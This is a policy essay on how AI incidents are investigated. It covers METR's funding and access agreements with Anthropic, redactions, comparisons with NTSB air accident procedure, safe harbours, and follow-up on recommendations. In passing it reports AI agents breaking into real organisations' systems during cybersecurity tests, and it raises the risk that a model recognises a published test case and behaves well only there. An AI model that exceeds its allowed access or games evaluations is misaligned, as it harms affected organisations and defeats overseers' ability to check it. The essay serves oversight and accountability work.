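Most people will never see the records behind an investigation, so they have to decide whether to trust the investigators. Their trust depends on who chose and paid the investigators, who set the scope, who could redact the report, and whether the investigators needed the company's consent to publish. METR examined the OpenAI incident on terms that OpenAI had largely set, and has also worked inside Anthropic under several different agreements.

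### Who chooses and pays

Some of the best evidence that these choices matter comes from audits of factory pollution. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid the private auditors who measured their emissions. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, describes an experiment with 473 factories. The researchers assigned auditors at random to a randomly chosen group of these factories, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund, and remeasured some of the emissions as a check. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories they audited went on to pollute less. Because the researchers made all these changes together, the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed.

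METR's funding partly follows this model. It took no payment from Anthropic for its latest assessment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. It can therefore risk displeasing a company more easily than a consultancy that depends on fees can, but it still needs the company's permission for any access.

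*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to the company and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally count as conflicted. METR once stated, in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, that it had not intended to claim to have audited anything or to provide meaningful oversight.

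These ties have not kept METR from publishing criticism. METR (2026) concluded in May that an Anthropic report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a staff survey that provided little evidence about the overall risk. This is some evidence that METR does not simply approve what it reviews. It is weaker evidence that METR would publish something seriously damaging, since outsiders cannot see what it left out.

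Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that independent evaluators should not hold shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. One of Anthropic's evaluators is the consultancy Accenture. Accenture is far too large to depend on Anthropic, but since December 2025 the two companies have had a partnership to sell services built on Anthropic's models, so Accenture has a commercial reason to stay on good terms. A stricter test of independence would also exclude business partners.

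Someone other than the company's management could choose the evaluator. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who own no shares in the company but elect some of its directors, can request an outside review of the company's risk reports. The Trust had not requested one for the August 2026 report when Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, urged it to request one for the next. British financial regulators can go further and appoint an expert to examine a bank at the bank's expense. A similar rule for AI would make companies pay for investigations without letting them choose the investigator. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Anthropic plans to propose, by 15 December 2026, how governments could support evaluators who work inside companies, including their funding and independence.

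### METR's agreements with Anthropic

In September 2026 METR and Anthropic agreed that METR would investigate the incidents in which Anthropic's models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. METR does not appear to have published its findings yet. On 5 December its home page featured its investigation of the OpenAI incident but no report on the Anthropic incidents. Outsiders cannot tell whether the work is continuing, has stalled over redactions or has stopped.

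In a broader arrangement that followed on 15 October, Anthropic gave six METR employees laptops, office space and access to internal tools similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but can demand redactions within categories set in advance. These include customer data, legally privileged material and information about model architectures (Сизов, 2026, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*). METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified, provided it does not reveal what was redacted. The weak point is that Anthropic decides whether something falls into a category, as EconoTimes notes. If METR found that a flaw in a model's design had defeated a safeguard, Anthropic could classify most of the explanation as information about model architecture.

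METR worked under looser terms when it assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It published the assessment on 5 November, after the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff had worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models. Brinsa (2026) writes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR kept sole control of its methods and conclusions, but that Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR did not request or receive access to try the unreleased models.

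Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if it were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic could redact any non-public information and removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. This right to redact is much broader than the categories announced in October, possibly because the assessment had begun two months earlier, under older terms.

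### What a redaction statement can do

METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and to say whether any finding depended heavily on them. It published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. It also quoted Anthropic's explanation that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers."

Such a statement keeps readers from mistaking the published evidence for all the evidence. This matters here because the published evidence is weak. METR's main public measure is an index that combines many benchmarks. Anthropic's scores on it rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, but other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. A reader who thought METR had no other evidence could reasonably dismiss its conclusion. The statement also has a disadvantage for the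 company, because the public learns from it how much the company withheld.

An evaluator who has read both the private and public versions of a document can also warn readers about the public one. In August, Anthropic publicly reported that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa writes that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models of mid-July posed a low catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

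Readers cannot check a conclusion that rests on hidden evidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, infers that METR has a stronger case than the one it was allowed to publish. But METR warns that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers cannot tell from the statement whether another expert who saw that evidence would agree with METR. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, also accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but defended them, saying that they removed commercially sensitive details that could show other developers how to go faster.

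A redaction statement may also miss evidence that was never in the draft. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* recorded no specific redactions that Anthropic had asked METR to comment on. But the Anthropic report it reviewed relied substantially on internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey that the report only summarised, and METR did not assess whether leaving out the underlying data was appropriate. A better statement would list separately what the company redacted, what it left out of its own report, which requests it refused, and what the investigators never requested.

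The case for publishing the evidence itself is stronger in AI than in accounting. An accountant's one-page opinion is useful because detailed standards define what it means. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that AI has no settled methods for measuring whether a system might try to undermine human control, so auditors have few standards to apply. Researchers can develop such standards only if they can see and dispute the evidence. Cotra works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity.

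Some redactions are necessary, because publishing a method for training models faster could speed up the development that worries the evaluators. But someone other than the company could decide which ones. METR (2025) compared the redacted and full versions of an earlier Anthropic report and found the redactions justified on balance, though it could not overrule them. A judge can overrule redactions. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California complained in its *Order on Sealing Motions in Bartz et al v. Anthropic PBC* (2026) that "an epidemic of oversealing plagued both sides" of a lawsuit over Anthropic's use of books. An earlier judge had rejected every pending request for secrecy, and the parties then narrowed their redactions. Companies will probably redact less if they have to justify each redaction to someone who can refuse it. A regulator or retired judge could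 play this role for AI investigations, and could set a date for publishing details that will lose their commercial value.

### How air accident investigators work

People in aviation have had decades to work out who should control an investigation. Under Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation, which the UN aviation agency ICAO maintains, the sole purpose of an investigation is to prevent accidents and incidents, and others assign blame or liability.

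In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates aircraft accidents. It needs help from the companies involved, because the manufacturer knows the aircraft best, so it makes the airline, the manufacturer and sometimes the pilots' union "parties" to the investigation. Parties provide technical staff, who work under the NTSB's lead investigator, but cannot send lawyers or insurers to represent them. They can propose conclusions, but the NTSB writes the analysis and determines the probable cause.

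The NTSB can also expel a party. It expelled Tesla in April 2018, after the company published information that investigators had not yet verified about the crash that killed Walter Huang. Tesla said it had chosen to withdraw. Tesla still had to supply information, because the NTSB can subpoena it.

| Question | METR's November assessment | US air accident investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the investigator? | Anthropic and METR, by agreement | Congress, by law |
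| Who pays? | METR's funders, with free model use from Anthropic | Taxpayers |
| Can the company refuse a request? | Yes | Not lawfully, if the NTSB issues a valid subpoena |
| Who decides what stays secret? | Anthropic | The NTSB, within limits set by law |
| Who writes the conclusions? | METR | The NTSB |

American law protects some of what investigators collect. The NTSB cannot release a cockpit voice recording, though it publishes the relevant parts of a transcript. If a claimant needs more for a fair trial, a judge can examine the recording in private and release parts under a confidentiality order. Trade secrets have weaker protection, since the NTSB can publish them to protect health and safety after giving the company a chance to comment.

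No part of an NTSB report may serve as evidence in a lawsuit for damages. The NTSB interprets this ban as covering its conclusions, including the probable cause, but not the separate factual reports by its investigators. A bereaved family can therefore use a measurement of a cracked engine part in court, but needs its own expert to testify that the crack caused the crash.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

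An airliner crash is almost impossible to hide, but often only the developer knows that an agent has left its test environment. An AI investigation board would therefore depend on reporting duties that cover near misses, and on companies to keep records that the agent cannot alter. Aviation regulators solved the record-keeping problem by requiring airliners to carry crash-resistant recorders, so the recorders are already on board when an accident happens.

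AI systems also change much faster than aircraft. The NTSB often takes one to two years to finish a major investigation, which is acceptable when an aircraft design stays in service for 30 years. Anthropic's early-warning threshold concerned models from mid-July, and the company already had newer models when METR published its doubts in November. An AI board would need to publish early findings within weeks and focus its recommendations on practices that outlast a model, such as how a company isolates its tests from the internet.

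For larger aircraft, Annex 13 provides for a preliminary report after 30 days. If the final report is not public within a year, the investigating country must publish a statement of progress on each anniversary. AI investigations would need such statements more often, perhaps every two months. For example, the public does not know the status of METR's investigation of the Anthropic incidents.

The shortage of independent experts is harder to solve. The party system works partly because the NTSB employs engineers who can tell when a manufacturer's explanation is wrong. METR's team for the November assessment was small, and many people qualified to join it have worked for a developer, have friends at one or hope to work for one. Evaluators also need expertise in more than models. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, pointed out in October that an evaluator who tests only a model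 can miss the effect of the software around it.

A public board could train its own staff, pay them well and bar them for a year or two from joining any company they had investigated. Until it had enough trained staff, it could borrow engineers from a rival developer. They would understand the technology and have no reason to protect the company under investigation, but they might exaggerate its faults or take its secrets back to their employer. The board could limit these risks by letting them check specific technical claims, but not choose the evidence or write the conclusions.

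Separating prevention from blame carries over more easily. Regulators and courts can still run their own inquiries alongside the board's, but it is difficult to decide how much of the board's evidence they may use.

### The dispute over safe harbours

GovAI wants regulators to pilot safe harbours, which limit the legal consequences of reporting an incident or cooperating with investigators.

People report more when reporting does not expose them to punishment. In 2001 Denmark introduced confidential, penalty-free reporting for aviation. The Danish air traffic control service received about 980 reports in the first year, compared with 15 the year before. The increase gave the service far more to learn from, though it does not prove that flying became safer.

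The incentive for a company can be written as a simple inequality. Suppose that reporting an incident exposes a developer to a cost R. If it hides the incident, there is a probability q that someone finds out, and the developer then pays the full damages D and a penalty F. A developer that cares only about money reports when

R < q(D + F)

If a company would owe $10 million in damages whether it reports or is found out, and the chance of discovery is 20%, the penalty for silence has to exceed $40 million before reporting is cheaper. If a safe harbour cuts the cost of reporting to $4 million, a penalty of just over $10 million is enough. California's SB 53 allows at most $1 million per violation. Real companies also care about their reputations and may misjudge the risk of discovery, but the calculation shows why a safe harbour works best alongside a penalty for silence.

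The objection to a safe harbour is that it can shield negligence. Suppose OpenAI could gain immunity by telling investigators why its staff let the ExploitGym test continue after the warning of 27 June. Hugging Face might then have to bear its own losses, even if a court would have found that decision careless. A company might also take more risks if it knew a prompt confession would protect it.

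American aviation limits this danger by attaching conditions to the protection it gives pilots who report. A pilot who sends a report to NASA within ten days can avoid a fine or suspension for breaking a safety rule, though the regulator can still record the violation. The protection does not cover deliberate violations, crimes, accidents, or pilots whom the regulator has found in violation in the previous five years.

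One compromise is to protect what people tell investigators but leave the underlying facts open to courts. American patient safety law does roughly this. Hospitals can send confidential analyses of medical errors to specialist organisations, and claimants generally cannot obtain those analyses, but the patient's medical records remain available. AI investigations could follow the same rule.

| Material | Open to a court hearing a claim? | Reason |
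|---|---|---|
| Interviews with investigators | No, unless the witness lied | Staff may otherwise keep quiet or speak only through lawyers |
| The company's analysis written for investigators | No | Companies should have no reason to avoid looking for their own mistakes |
| Logs, transcripts, settings and model versions | Yes | They existed whether or not anyone investigated |
| Emails and alerts from before the incident | Yes | They show what staff knew at the time |
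| The investigators' factual findings | Yes | Claimants should not have to pay to establish the same facts again |
| The investigators' opinion on the cause | No | Companies would otherwise fight every sentence as if it were a verdict |

Under these rules, Hugging Face could obtain the warning of 27 June and the messages in which staff discussed it, and could question those staff under oath, but it could not use what they had told the safety investigators. Investigators could still learn why the decision had seemed reasonable, which they need to know to prevent a similar one.

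An agent's written reasoning should stay open to disclosure, even though it may resemble a cockpit conversation. The law protects cockpit recordings largely to preserve the crew's privacy and to let pilots speak freely, and a developer has no similar claim on behalf of its agent. Transcripts can contain users' personal data, but a court can remove or restrict it.

Companies would probably test the limits of this protection, for example by labeling an ordinary engineering review "prepared for investigators" to keep it out of court. Hospitals and patients have fought many cases over such labels. A workable rule would protect only documents that a company creates after an incident and solely for the investigation. The protection should lapse if the company conceals or destroys evidence. A regulator must remain free to order a dangerous system offline, even if it learned of the danger from a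 protected report.

### What happens after the report

The US transport secretary, whose department includes the aviation regulator, must answer an NTSB recommendation within 90 days and explain any refusal, but companies have no duty to respond. In September 2017, after a fatal Autopilot crash, the NTSB recommended that Tesla and five other carmakers restrict their driver-assistance systems to the conditions they were designed for. The other five replied, but in February 2020 the NTSB's chairman complained that Tesla still had not done so after 881 days.

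The crash that killed Naibel Benavides Leon happened during this silence. If Tesla had restricted Autopilot to the highways it was designed for, George McGee could not have used it on a road that ended at a stop sign. He was also pressing the accelerator, so he might have crashed anyway.

For AI, investigators could publish each recommendation with a named recipient and a deadline for replying of perhaps 30 days, or a few days if the danger continues. The company would have to accept the recommendation, propose another solution or refuse and give reasons. A public register could show which replies were overdue. A regulator could turn an ignored recommendation into an order, so investigators would not need the power to enforce recommendations themselves.

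A developer can accept a recommendation without fixing the fault, so someone outside the team that made the repair should try to make the repair fail, using cases the team has not seen. They should repeat the test when the developer releases a new model, because retraining can bring back a behaviour that an earlier repair had removed. Investigators should also keep some variants of each case private, because published incidents tend to end up in training data, and a later model might recognise a famous case and behave well only on that case.

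A fault found at one developer may also exist at others. In 2026, agents built by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all reached real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. A warning soon after the first case might have led the other developers to check their network settings. When American aviation regulators find an unsafe condition in one aircraft that is likely to exist in others of the same design, they can order all operators of that design to inspect or repair their aircraft. An AI regulator could likewise require all developers of advanced agents to check for a specific weakness and report what they find.

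Anthropic's argument for its November redactions, that details could help competitors go faster, is much weaker here, because learning that a test environment had an open internet connection would do little to speed up a rival. But publishing an unrepaired flaw could help attackers, so investigators should first warn developers in confidence. Security researchers commonly give a software company 90 days to repair a flaw before they publish it, and AI investigators could adopt a similar limit.
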